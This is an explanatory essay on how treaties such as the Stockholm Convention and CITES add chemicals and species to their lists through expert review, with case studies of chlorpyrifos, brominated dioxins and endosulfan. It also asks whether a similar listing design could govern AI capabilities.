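# How treaty lists add new hazards through expert review, and whether AI could be controlled the same way

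## How a treaty list adds new hazards over time

Some international treaties set out states' duties in the main text and list the chemicals, species or drugs those duties apply to in an annex, appendix or schedule. These treaties also include a procedure for changing the list, so that member states (the parties) can add a new item, a step diplomats call listing, without renegotiating the duties.

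CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, keeps its trade rules separate from its lists of species. In the Centre for International Law's text of the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973), Article III sets the conditions for trading any species in Appendix I. The exporting state may grant a permit only if its scientific authority has advised that the export will not harm the species' survival, and the importing state must be satisfied that the buyer does not want the specimen for primarily commercial purposes. Because the species are named in Appendix I and not in Article III, the parties can vote to add a species of parrot to the appendix, and Article III then applies to it unchanged.

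Changing a treaty's list is much easier than changing its body. To amend the body of CITES, two thirds of the parties voting must adopt the new text, and then two thirds of all parties must deposit a formal acceptance, which in many countries means going through the legislature. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that accepted it. An amendment to the lists in Appendix I or II needs only the two-thirds vote. It takes effect 90 days after the meeting for every party except those that file a reservation, or opt-out. These treaties can be updated quickly mostly because a state that does nothing is bound by a change to the list, but not by a change to the body.

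### The main treaties

The Stockholm Convention aims to protect people and the environment from persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that resist breaking down, build up in living things and travel far from where they were released. Parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B, and reduce releases of those in Annex C, which arise as unwanted by-products. The Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of member states that takes the binding decisions, adds chemicals on the advice of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC), a body of 31 experts. The convention had 186 parties in 2024, according to the *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks.

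CITES exists to keep international trade from driving species to extinction. Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction, Appendix II mainly lists species that could become threatened if trade were unregulated, and Appendix III lists species that one state protects at home and wants other states' help with. The member governments decide which species go in the first two appendices by voting at their conference.

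The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they have. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by their value for weapons and how much industry uses them: Schedule 1 chemicals have high weapons potential and little or no industrial use, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Inspection and declaration duties are heaviest for Schedule 1. Member states control changes to the schedules through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also runs the inspections.

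The Rotterdam Convention covers international trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and is meant to inform countries about these imports before they arrive. A Chemical Review Committee recommends chemicals for the treaty's Annex III, and the Conference of the Parties must agree to each one by consensus.

The UN drug conventions, chiefly the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs and the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, limit the drugs in their schedules largely to medical and scientific use. Experts at the World Health Organization assess a substance and recommend a schedule for it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 elected states, then votes on the recommendation.

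### Duties to report and duties to stop

A procedural obligation requires a state to report, notify, assess or consult, but does not restrict the activity itself. A substantive control bans the activity, limits it or attaches conditions to it. The same chemical can be subject to both. In the Centre for International Law's text of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), Article 15 requires each party to report to the secretariat how much it produces, imports and exports of every chemical in Annexes A and B, or to give a reasonable estimate. A state could meet this procedural obligation without reducing production. Article 3 imposes a substantive control by requiring each party to prohibit the production and use of the chemicals in Annex A, subject to the annex's exemptions.

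The Stockholm Convention, CITES and the Chemical Weapons Convention all had substantive duties and something on their lists from the start. None of them began as an agreement to share information, with bans added later as the science came in. The Stockholm negotiators wrote the ban in Article 3 and placed twelve pollutants in the annexes at the same time, including the pesticides aldrin and DDT, the industrial chemicals known as PCBs, and dioxins. CITES started with its permit rules and the first versions of Appendices I and II. The Chemical Weapons Convention contained both its prohibition and its schedules when it opened for signature in 1993.

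A new listing in such a treaty applies existing duties to one more item. In 2025 the Stockholm parties added the insecticide chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals to Annex A, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). They had to decide which uses of chlorpyrifos would stay legal for a time, but the 2001 text already covered what elimination means, how exports to non-members work and who reports to whom.

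Listing a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention, by contrast, triggers duties of information and consent. According to the convention's guide, *The Prior Informed Consent (PIC) Procedure*, every party first receives a document setting out the chemical's risks. Each party must then decide whether to accept future imports, and the secretariat publishes these decisions every six months. Exporting states must ensure that their companies comply with importers' decisions. A party that refuses imports must refuse them from every source and stop making the chemical for its own market, so that it cannot use the procedure to protect a domestic producer.

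A Rotterdam listing can therefore lead to a ban on a particular shipment, but the importing government makes that decision, and another government may allow the chemical in. Chasek (2023), in *The Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*, stresses that a listing neither bans a chemical nor stops its export, but adds that many parties treat it as a ban anyway.

### From nomination to removal

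The procedures differ a good deal in detail, but they have the same working parts, and they run in roughly the same order.

The process starts with a nomination, a formal proposal to add an item to the list. Any party to the Stockholm Convention may propose a chemical, and any party to CITES may propose a species if the text reaches the secretariat at least 150 days before the meeting. Rotterdam nominations mostly result from national law. A party that bans or severely restricts a chemical for health or environmental reasons must notify the secretariat, and the chemical goes to the review committee once two valid notifications have arrived from different regions of the world. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's page on the *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* reports that the committee had up to 22 new notifications to consider in September 2026, concerning eight chemicals,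 and six more pesticides left over from the year before.

A nominated item must then meet the treaty's criteria. The Stockholm Convention sets out its criteria in Annex D, which the parties can change only by consensus. They can list a chemical by a three-quarters vote if attempts at consensus fail, so the criteria are harder to change than the list. CITES puts its basic criteria in the body of the treaty. One of them admits species that are not in danger themselves if states must regulate them to control trade in a species that is. For example, if inspectors cannot tell the skins of two species apart, both species need to be listed.

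The treaties differ most in how they use expert review. Under the Stockholm Convention, POPRC, a committee of government-designated specialists in chemicals, screens each proposal, assesses the risk and then evaluates possible controls. The Rotterdam committee checks whether national notifications meet the treaty's criteria. Under the text of CITES, the secretariat consults the other parties and interested bodies and circulates their responses, and the proposal then goes to a vote without needing an expert committee's approval.

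In every one of these treaties, experts make recommendations and governments decide. The Stockholm COP must take "due account" of POPRC's recommendations, including any scientific uncertainty, and must decide in a precautionary manner, but it can decline them. The outcome can also depend on the voting rule. Two thirds of those voting can pass a CITES listing over the objections of the rest, while a single party can hold up a listing under the Rotterdam Convention, which requires consensus.

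The listing then takes legal effect, usually after a delay that gives states time to change their laws or opt out. The delay is 90 days from the end of the meeting for CITES, and one year after the UN Secretary-General notifies the parties of the decision for the Stockholm annexes.

Exemptions keep certain uses of a listed item legal. Some exemptions are general. For example, the Stockholm Convention's bans do not cover quantities used for laboratory-scale research, and CITES waives its permits for labelled museum specimens that registered scientific institutions lend one another without payment. Other exemptions apply to a single entry. In the Stockholm Convention's annexes as revised in 2019, the entry for the insecticide lindane allows no production but permits use as a second-line treatment for head lice and scabies, while the entry for endrin, another insecticide, allows no production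 or use.

Treaty drafters have thought least about the last part, removal. Under CITES it needs no separate procedure, because the parties can take a species off Appendix I or II, or move it to the less strict of the two, by the same vote that would add one. A state that placed a species in Appendix III can withdraw it without a vote, and the withdrawal takes effect 30 days after the secretariat passes on the notice. Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention, by contrast, sets out the steps for listing a chemical but no matching steps for removing one.

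### Starting with a short list, or an empty one

Applying this design to artificial intelligence requires three terms. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the models that qualify change from year to year. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Its developer cannot recall the copies. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written FLOP. It appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

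An AI treaty on this pattern would set out duties in its body, such as duties to report, test or refrain, and its list would specify which capabilities, models or methods those duties covered. This should appeal to people who fear that premature rules will lock in restrictions designed for one year's systems, or burden useful work because of a danger that never appears. States could agree now on the duties, the criteria and the reviewers, start with very few items or none, and add an item only when somebody had made the case for it. They might also find it easier to agree on fair criteria before anyone knows whose product will be the first to meet them.

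How much this should reassure them depends on the criteria for listing, because a list does not in itself require strong evidence. Under Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention, a lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop a proposal from going forward. The negotiators of an AI treaty could adopt the same standard of evidence, or a higher or lower one.

The opposite worry is that states could sign, claim to have dealt with the problem and never add anything to an empty list. The record of existing treaties is somewhat reassuring. By 2019 the Stockholm Convention's Annex A had 26 entries, only nine of which came from the original twelve pollutants, and the parties had amended it at six meetings in a row from 2009. At the CITES conference in late 2025, governments considered 50 listing proposals and extended protection to 77 species, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting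 of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025).

These lists had entries from the start, though. Governments that joined the Stockholm Convention accepted its controls together with an initial list of twelve chemicals: nine to eliminate, DDT to restrict, and dioxins and furans to reduce as by-products. Governments proposing later additions could cite those twelve as precedents. An AI treaty with an empty list would have no such precedents, and its first listing would be the first real test of whether the parties agreed on what to control. Among the main treaties, CITES Appendix III comes closest to having started empty. Only a party can list a species there, so the treaty's wording implies that the appendix was empty when CITES came into force. But one state can add a species without the others' approval, and the resulting duties are light: exports from the listing state need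 a permit, and specimens from elsewhere usually need a certificate of origin. Appendix III is therefore weak evidence of how an initially empty list would work if additions required a vote and led to a ban.

Making the duties mild might not help either. Chasek reports that some of those involved regard a Rotterdam listing as the first step towards an eventual ban, and that producer countries and companies lobby against listings for that reason, even though a listing requires only information and consent. If governments expect a reporting duty on an AI capability to turn into a prohibition later, they have a motive to resist that duty too. If the experts publish their findings before the governments decide, an observer can at least tell whether a list is waiting for evidence or is stuck. The Rotterdam committee did this when it recommended listing chrysotile asbestos in 2006, and the parties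 had still not adopted the recommendation in 2023.

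## Scientific review before listing under the Stockholm Convention

Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention divides the work of POPRC, its expert committee, into three stages. The committee screens a proposal against the criteria in Annex D, writes a risk profile under Annex E, and then evaluates possible controls under Annex F. The insecticide chlorpyrifos passed its screening in January 2022 and reached the governments in 2025, after one delay.

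### The proposal and the screening criteria

A party starts a review by sending the secretariat a proposal that identifies the chemical and gives evidence that it lasts a long time in the environment, builds up in living things, travels far from its source and does harm. The party must also state why it is concerned and why the chemical needs global control. Other parties and the secretariat may help it prepare the proposal. The secretariat then checks only whether the proposal contains the information that Annex D requires. If it does, the secretariat must forward it to POPRC.

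POPRC then decides whether the evidence meets the Annex D criteria. A chemical must meet all four, but the annex accepts more than one kind of evidence for each.

| Property | Number in Annex D | Evidence without a fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is persistent enough in some other way |
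| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, where no such data exist, log Kow above 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high toxicity or build-up in other species; monitoring data from living things |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for a chemical that moves significantly through the air | Worrying levels measured far from any source; monitoring data that point to transport; chemical properties or models that show the potential for it |
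| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment; toxicity data that indicate potential damage |

A half-life is the time in which half of a substance breaks down. The bioconcentration factor is the ratio of a chemical's concentration in an animal, usually a fish, to its concentration in the surrounding water. If nobody has measured that, the committee can use log Kow, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a chemical's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, to its concentration in water. A value of 5 means the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times higher. Chemicals with such high values tend to collect in body fat.

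These numbers rule out some arguments. If good studies put a chemical's half-life in soil at nine months, a government that wants to protect a producer cannot argue that nine months is too short to matter. It has to dispute the studies or argue about one of the other properties. And because the negotiators fixed the numbers in 2001, nobody can accuse the committee of choosing a threshold to target a particular company's product.

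The committee still has to use judgement. Many chemicals break down more slowly in the cold or the dark, so studies can report different half-lives for the same substance, and the committee must decide which to rely on. The criterion for harm has no numerical threshold. A high enough figure is sufficient to meet the criteria for persistence and bioaccumulation, but a chemical can also meet them on other evidence. Article 8 requires the committee to apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way" and to weigh all the information together.

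The committee used that flexibility in January 2021 when it screened UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from ultraviolet light. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), members agreed that UV-328 met the criteria but still questioned whether plastic in the ocean and seabirds could carry it over long distances, so they decided to write guidance on long-range transport. By 2025, when the same question came up about another group of chemicals, Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, could point to committee documents that now recognised plastic as a means of transport.

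If the committee is satisfied, it publishes its evaluation and invites all parties and observers to send information for the next stage. Otherwise it sets the proposal aside. The proposing state can resubmit the proposal with further arguments. If the committee rejects it again, the state can take the matter to the COP, which may overrule the committee and order the review to continue.

A chemical that passes the screening moves on to a fuller risk profile, with no commitment to ban it. Norway and the European Union each nominated a flame retardant used in plastics for the committee's meeting in September 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* explained beforehand that members had to decide only whether to draft a risk profile for each. Chlorpyrifos, which the European Union had proposed, passed the screening in January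 2022, and the committee was to prepare a draft profile for its next meeting, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

### The risk profile

Annex E lists the data to collect on a chemical, including where and in what quantities companies produce it, how people use it, how it escapes, how toxic it is and what monitoring has found. The list also includes exposure near the source and far away, and any existing assessments by national regulators. Between the annual meetings, a working group of members and observers drafts the risk profile and circulates it for technical comments. The full committee then debates the revised draft.

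The members have to decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to lead to significant harm to human health or the environment, such that global action is warranted. Annex E sets no numerical threshold for "likely" or "significant". Harm near the source is not enough, so a pesticide that poisoned farm workers but broke down within a few kilometres would be a matter for national law or the Rotterdam Convention. The screening criteria treat transport and harm separately, and a nominating state can use one set of studies to show that a chemical reaches the Arctic and another to show that it damages the liver. In the risk profile, the committee has to connect the two by showing that what arrives in distant places is likely to do damage there.

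The committee postponed its decision on chlorpyrifos at this stage in September 2022, after some members questioned how severe its adverse effects were. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) reported the next month that the committee would collect more information and continue the discussion. The committee adopted the risk profile in October 2023.

If the committee is not persuaded by a profile, it can also set the proposal aside. The proposing state may then ask the COP to have the committee collect more information for up to a year and reconsider the proposal. If the committee sets it aside again, the COP can send the chemical to the next stage itself.

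### Controls, costs and alternatives

Once the committee has decided that a chemical warrants global action, it weighs the options for controlling it in a risk management evaluation. Annex F lists matters to consider, without pass-or-fail criteria: how well each possible control would work and what it would cost, whether safer products exist and whether people can obtain and afford them, the effects on health, farming and the economy, and what would happen to waste and old stocks. The committee then recommends whether governments should consider listing the chemical, in which annex, and with which exemptions, if any.

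The committee did this for chlorpyrifos in September 2024. Caren Rauert, the German member who had drafted the evaluation, said that alternatives existed for every use and that 42 countries had already banned the insecticide, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024). She presented a choice between a full prohibition in Annex A and a listing in Annex A or B that would leave some uses legal. Seven members immediately backed the full prohibition.

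Others thought the draft made the switch look too easy. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, said it ignored the exemptions parties had asked for and the cost of alternatives in developing countries. An observer from China said the alternatives cost three to four times as much as chlorpyrifos and worked less well. John Mumbo of Kenya wanted time to test alternatives that nobody had studied in tropical conditions. The member from Jordan replied that POPRC was a scientific committee and that the COP could deal with such concerns.

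The committee's chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, told members that an exemption needed a scientific basis and cited papers that China had submitted as an example of suitable evidence. Mumbo asked how countries without China's capacity could be expected to produce anything similar. The concern was fair, and the outcomes partly support it. China's requests for rice, citrus and peanuts succeeded, but Cameroon's request for cotton failed. So did a request for maize from Bondi Nyuma Gevao of Sierra Leone, who had asked his ministry for details and was still waiting for a reply. However, the chair of the group that negotiated the text said it had discussed cotton and maize thoroughly and concluded that affordable alternatives were available for both. Kenya also obtained an exemption for treating ticks in cattle, so a lack of resources did not always prevent a request from succeeding.

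The committee recommended listing chlorpyrifos in Annex A, with exemptions for those uses and a few others, including control of locusts, sugarcane beetles and termites in building foundations. To settle the remaining disagreement, it added a note that some countries might need more time to phase out chlorpyrifos on other crops. The Cameroonian member still had reservations and asked for the meeting report to record them, but he did not block the decision. When governments listed chlorpyrifos the following year, they added more exemptions.

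### Who has to prove what

When the committee decides on the risk profile, it applies Article 8's rule on scientific uncertainty: "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding." The committee must still find that harm is likely. The rule does not specify how much evidence that finding requires, or whether the burden of proof falls on the states that want a listing or on those that oppose one.

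In October 2025, POPRC met in Rome for its twenty-first session to consider a draft risk profile on brominated dioxins and furans. These compounds form unintentionally, for example when people burn or recycle plastics and electronics that contain brominated flame retardants. Switzerland had proposed adding them to Annex C, the list of unwanted by-products, which has included their chlorinated relatives since 2001. The proposal also covered versions containing both bromine and chlorine. The committee had agreed in 2024 that the group met the screening criteria.

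The evidence was patchy because the group is large and scientists have studied only some of the compounds. The POPs Review Committee's *Draft risk profile* counts 75 brominated dioxins and 135 brominated furans, which differ in the number and position of their bromine atoms. Mixed compounds bring the theoretical total to as many as 4,200, according to Andreas Buser, the Swiss member who drafted the profile. Buser told the meeting that compounds with four to eight halogen atoms definitely met the persistence criterion, those with two or three probably did, and those with a single bromine atom probably did not.

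The draft relied for toxicity on read-across, in which scientists infer the properties of an untested chemical from those of a similar, tested one. An observer from Austria defended the method, saying that brominated dioxins bind to the same receptor in the body as chlorinated ones. Xiao replied that the method could introduce uncertainties, and Amit Raj, the Indian member, pointed to the lack of experimental and epidemiological studies.

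Three members, Xiao, Raj and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives, objected to adopting the profile. Xiao said that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the chemicals to move forward. He did not deny that the compounds travelled or harmed people, but he found the evidence too weak. He wanted studies of cancer in humans and wanted to be sure that the compounds found in remote places had not come from local sources. Raj cited papers on how little scientists knew about these substances, but the chair would not allow discussion of the papers because the other members had not had a chance to read them.

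Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia asked the objectors for evidence that the chemicals did not meet the criteria. She said they could provide none, and that a lack of certainty was no reason to stop. Supporters also stressed that the chemicals were similar to the dioxins already listed. Seppälä pointed out that the convention requires a chemical to be likely to harm people or the environment, so doubts about human health alone could not settle the matter. The chair agreed. Two other members complained that everyone in the smaller negotiating group had accepted that at least some of the chemicals met all the criteria.

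Neither side's account of the burden of proof comes from the treaty. The proposing party must supply evidence at the screening stage, and the committee must find that harm is likely, so Munyinda was asking for too much if she meant that a proposal should proceed unless somebody disproved it. Xiao's standard has a bigger problem, because it would require human cancer studies on hundreds of by-products that occur as mixtures. Those studies would take decades, if they could be done at all, and a committee that waited for them would be demanding close to the full certainty that Article 8 says it does not need. Xiao also argued that existing controls on chlorinated dioxins already reduced the brominated ones, and that monitoring brominated dioxins separately would be expensive and of little benefit. He may well be right, but the committee considers the value of a control only later, under Annex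 F.

The objectors had a stronger case about the link between transport and harm, because the risk profile has to establish that link. Earlier in the week, Martien Janssen, the Dutch member, had also questioned how significant the compounds were in remote regions. A narrower proposal might have answered some of the doubts. An observer from the United States thought the evidence was already sufficient for the compounds with four or more halogen atoms and suggested limiting the group to those. Buser was willing to review the scope, but the meeting ended without a narrower version.

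Dawson offered a compromise under which the committee would adopt the profile, go on collecting information about the disputed points and revise the text if necessary. Fifteen members spoke in favour. Raj asked what would happen if the committee adopted an incomplete profile and no further information appeared, and reminded members that the committee had deferred chlorpyrifos in the same situation. Xiao refused to choose between the options because he considered this a vote and thought the committee should decide everything by consensus. The committee deferred the decision to its next meeting and set up a working group to improve the evidence on transport and human health.

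The members could have voted. Article 19 of the convention requires the committee to make every effort to reach consensus on its recommendations, but allows a two-thirds majority of those present and voting as a last resort. POPRC has voted before, to move the pesticide endosulfan through all three stages. If only the fifteen supporters and three objectors had voted on the dioxins, the profile would have passed 15 to 3. It would have needed twenty votes if all thirty members in attendance had voted. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not record where the remaining members stood, though Dawson observed that most of the committee wanted to approve the profile.

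By choosing not to vote, the committee in practice put the burden of proof on a proposal's supporters, who had to convince its most sceptical member whatever the treaty says about uncertainty. Consensus has advantages, since governments may be more willing to implement a listing if their own experts agreed to the science, and an outvoted state could keep opposing the listing at the COP. But without a vote, members could use the precaution rule only to try to persuade one another, and three of them were able to resist it.

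Official accounts of the meeting differ on what the members disagreed about. The BRS Secretariat, which serves the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, wrote in its press release *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025) that the committee agreed that the chemicals met all the criteria and disagreed only about whether they warranted global controls. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, however, quotes the chair of the negotiating group as reporting that members could not agree on whether the chemicals met the criteria for transport and human health. METI also wrote that members had not agreed that the available information pointed to serious adverse effects. The secretariat's account fits the 2024 screening better than it fits the argument in Rome.

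The secretariat calculated that the deferral had moved the earliest possible listing to 2029. The COP normally meets every two years, so the effect of a year's delay depends on when it happens. Had the committee adopted the dioxin profile in 2025, it could have evaluated the controls in 2026, in time for the COP in 2027. Adopting it in 2026 pushes the evaluation to 2027 at the earliest, after that COP has met. Chlorpyrifos had to wait until 2023 to clear the risk profile stage, a year after two other groups of chemicals, but governments listed all three at the same meeting in 2025.

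The revised dioxin profile was on the agenda when POPRC met again on 21–25 September 2026. The secretariat had invited comments on it that March, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Call for information and follow-up to the twenty-first meeting*. The convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* lists the item and announces a briefing on the outcomes. It does not give the decision, so it is unclear from these sources whether the extra year of evidence persuaded the objectors.

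### How often governments follow the committee

Governments have listed all 25 chemicals or groups of chemicals that POPRC has recommended. By the secretariat's count, the convention controlled 37 in October 2025, of which 12 were on the original lists and 25 were added later. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gave the number of listed recommendations as 22 in its report on the October 2025 meeting, but it had printed the same figure in September 2024, before the COP added chlorpyrifos and the two other groups.

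This record is impressive, but it covers only the decision to list. Governments have changed the exemptions the committee proposed, as they did with chlorpyrifos. A listing with many exemptions counts as a success, as a complete ban does.

The perfect record also leaves out proposals that have not yet reached the COP. States nominate the committee's members, so a government that dislikes a proposal can often expect members to raise its objections during the scientific review, years before the COP votes. The committee decided to draft a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, at its second meeting in 2006, but did not recommend listing them until its twelfth, in 2016. The ten-year delay did not count against the record because governments had no recommendation to reject.

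The delay is easier to see under the Rotterdam Convention because, in cases like chrysotile asbestos, it comes after the committee has recommended listing. Under the Stockholm Convention, most resistance to listing itself seems to surface earlier, among the experts. After the dioxin deferral, no new chemical was ready for the 2027 COP. IISD, the institute that publishes the bulletin, reported that this will be the first COP since 2009 with no additions to consider.

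## Who sits on review committees and how industry influences them

Resistance to a Stockholm listing tends to appear among the experts, so it matters who chooses them. Governments nominate candidates for POPRC, and the COP appoints members from among them by region. Africa and the Asia-Pacific region have eight seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean have five, and Central and Eastern Europe has three. The other seven go to Western Europe and a few countries grouped with it, such as Canada and New Zealand. The United States never joined the convention, so it can send only observers.

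Members serve overlapping terms of about four years, but the committee can still lose a lot of experience at once. The COP's tenth meeting appointed 17 members to serve until 4 May 2026, according to the decision on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. In 2008, when 12 members were new, Ecuador's member wondered whether they had received proper training in the screening criteria, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *4th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2008).

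Other treaties fill their expert bodies differently.

| Body | Who appoints | Term | Conflicts of interest | How it decides | Who may attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPRC (Stockholm Convention) | The COP, from experts whom governments designate | About four years | Members declare interests and discuss them in a closed session before each meeting | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote as a last resort | Governments, UN bodies, industry and campaign groups |
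| WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (UN drug conventions) | WHO's Director-General, from a standing panel of advisers | Chosen meeting by meeting | Members declare interests and may not take instructions from governments | No votes on scientific questions; dissenters can put their views in the report | Closed, apart from a session for outside evidence |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board (Chemical Weapons Convention) | The OPCW's Director-General, from nominees of member states | Three years, renewable once | Members serve as individuals, not for their governments | Advises the Director-General; has no vote on the schedules | Outside experts by invitation |
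| Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (Montreal Protocol) | The protocol's parties | Up to four years, renewable | Members disclose interests; a job in industry does not disqualify them | Consensus, with minority views in the report | No observers, though outsiders can ask to present information |

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its panel and the technical committees beneath it include people who work for companies that make or use those chemicals. The parties wanted to know how quickly refrigerator makers, electronics plants and fire services could switch to alternatives, and many of the people who knew worked in those industries. Governments nominate POPRC's members, so companies have to influence that committee in other ways.

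### Members and their governments

POPRC members are supposed to answer to the treaty, not to a ministry at home. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2010) records that when Colombia's member asked whether working for a government created a conflict of interest, Masa Nagai, the convention's legal adviser, replied that members were accountable to the COP. But two years earlier, India's member had responded to a suspicion of bias by telling the committee that he represented his country's environment ministry. He wanted to make clear that he did not speak for the industry ministry or for industry.

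The suspicion arose over endosulfan, an insecticide that Indian companies produced in large quantities. The European Community had nominated it, and the committee had postponed the proposal in 2007. In 2008, India and China argued that the postponement broke the convention's rules and that the committee should therefore refuse to consider endosulfan. Members voted 24 to 2, with two abstentions, to consider it.

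They then spent the week arguing over all four screening criteria. On the last day Sweden's member, speaking for several others, called for a vote on whether endosulfan met them. India's member replied that the rules of procedure required consensus on matters of substance. Nagai advised that the convention allowed a two-thirds vote and took precedence over the rules. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, China's and India's members refused to take part, and the chair, Reiner Arndt of Germany, counted the other 24 members in the room as voting. Twenty-one supported the proposal, and the members from Germany, Ghana and Sierra Leone abstained. The two members' refusal to vote lowered the number of votes needed from 18 to 16, but the proposal would have passed anyway.

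The committee voted again in 2009 to move endosulfan beyond the risk profile, and in 2010 to recommend listing it in Annex A with exemptions. At the 2010 meeting, India's member wanted no further work on endosulfan until the committee had dealt with her country's earlier complaints. Of the 29 members present, 17 agreed to hold a vote and two opposed holding one. The recommendation then passed with 24 in favour, none against and five abstentions. Misra's *India still in endosulfan denial* names only four abstainers: Germany, Ghana, Nigeria and China. The fifth was presumably India, which Misra describes as opposing the ban.

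The Rotterdam Convention's review committee also considered endosulfan, in March 2009. Down To Earth's *India scuttles curb on endosulfan* (2009) reports that 28 of the committee's 29 members wanted to add the insecticide to that treaty's list, but India's member objected and India again blocked the listing. One government's opposition stopped endosulfan in the Rotterdam committee but only slowed it in POPRC, where a majority was prepared to vote. POPRC members were less willing to outvote colleagues in 2025, when they deferred a decision on the brominated dioxins.

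Showing that a member is following a government's position is harder when nobody admits to it. Xiao, the Chinese member, complained in 2025 that the committee's guides to the fluorinated chemicals covered by a listing contained duplicates, which could cause confusion and put countries in breach of the treaty. An observer from China made the same complaint in much the same terms, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. But the Belgian member and an observer from the European Union also agreed on what to ask manufacturers about chlorinated paraffins. Experts who read the same national data may reach the same view without instructions.

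The European Community nominated endosulfan, and European members also helped review it. France's member drafted the later assessments, and Sweden's member supplied the text for the 2008 vote. India's member complained that the nominating party had written that text. Arndt answered that it came out of a week of group discussion. India's member still had reason to object to how this looked, because a state that nominates a chemical has a stake in the outcome too.

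The conflict-of-interest rules were mostly about personal ties. In 2008 Ecuador's member suggested adding examples such as research grants from industry, papers written with industry scientists and seats on industry advisory committees. India's member, supported by an industry group, the World Chlorine Council, also wanted to add work for campaign groups. Ecuador agreed to leave the matter for later. By 2010 the committee had a proposed procedure in which the chair would consult the president of the COP and the head of the secretariat about what a member with a conflict could do. Arndt explained that such a member could attend as an observer on the chemical concerned but not take part in the decision.

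Declarations of personal financial interests do not reveal a government's commercial interests. The Indian state owned Hindustan Insecticides, one of the producers of the pesticide endosulfan, but an Indian official could truthfully declare that he had no shares in any pesticide company and received no money from one. Pesticide Action Network reports that, before one of the endosulfan meetings, two campaign groups objected to India taking part in the decision. But excluding every country that makes a chemical would remove much of the available knowledge about it and leave the decision to countries with little to lose from a ban.

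### Observers who argue in the room

Thirty members and 109 observers from 56 organisations and governments attended POPRC's meeting in October 2025. The ratio of observers to members was about the same in 2008, when 28 members met with 57 government observers and 43 people from non-governmental organisations. These figures do not show how many observers came from industry, because many observers represent governments and UN meetings usually count trade associations as non-governmental organisations, along with the groups that campaign against their products.

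Observers can speak in the full committee and in its contact groups, where members work through disputed points. Only members can join the smaller drafting groups or vote. At one of the meetings on the insecticide endosulfan, its defenders included two managers from the producer Excel Crop Care and a representative of Hindustan Insecticides, according to Pesticide Action Network's *Industry's dirty defense of endosulfan*. The network, which wanted a ban, conceded that they had a right to be there.

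Because the meetings are open, other people can challenge what an observer says. In 2010 an observer from the International Stewardship Centre told the committee that the US government and industry had found too little information to determine whether endosulfan disrupted hormones. An American observer replied that her government had not finished its review or reached any conclusion on the question. When the campaign group Pesticide Action Network said that Argentina had a range of alternatives for its essential uses, Argentina's member answered that farmers would need far larger volumes of many of them.

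The producers' arguments did not prevent any of the endosulfan votes. An observer's argument matters more when a member who can hold up a decision also makes it. In 2025, observers from Russia and China objected to the use of computer models in the dioxin profile. They could not hold up a decision, but Xiao, a member who could, had similar doubts about indirect evidence.

### Data that only producers hold

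Companies also influence a review through the information they supply. Excel Crop Care told the secretariat that it made 5,500 tonnes of endosulfan a year, about a quarter of world output. A draft of the committee's evaluation said that a global ban would cost Indian manufacturers 6,000 jobs and $40 million a year in exports. Pesticide Action Network called the figures implausible. Excel made more than half of India's endosulfan but had only about 1,200 employees, many of whom worked on other products. The 6,000 jobs may have included people at distributors and suppliers, which would make the figure less implausible. A committee of chemists had no obvious way to check. Arndt told members that such an evaluation compiled the information that countries and observers had sent in.

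Industry can also provide valuable information. In 2025 the committee began reviewing an exemption for PFOI, a fluorinated chemical present in tiny amounts in the production of some inhalers. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations reported that less than six grams of it was likely to escape into the environment and described the search for a replacement. The chair welcomed the detail. But the federation knew of only two companies that used the process, and could not say how many firms were involved in one of the products. Some committee members suspected there were other producers nobody had heard from.

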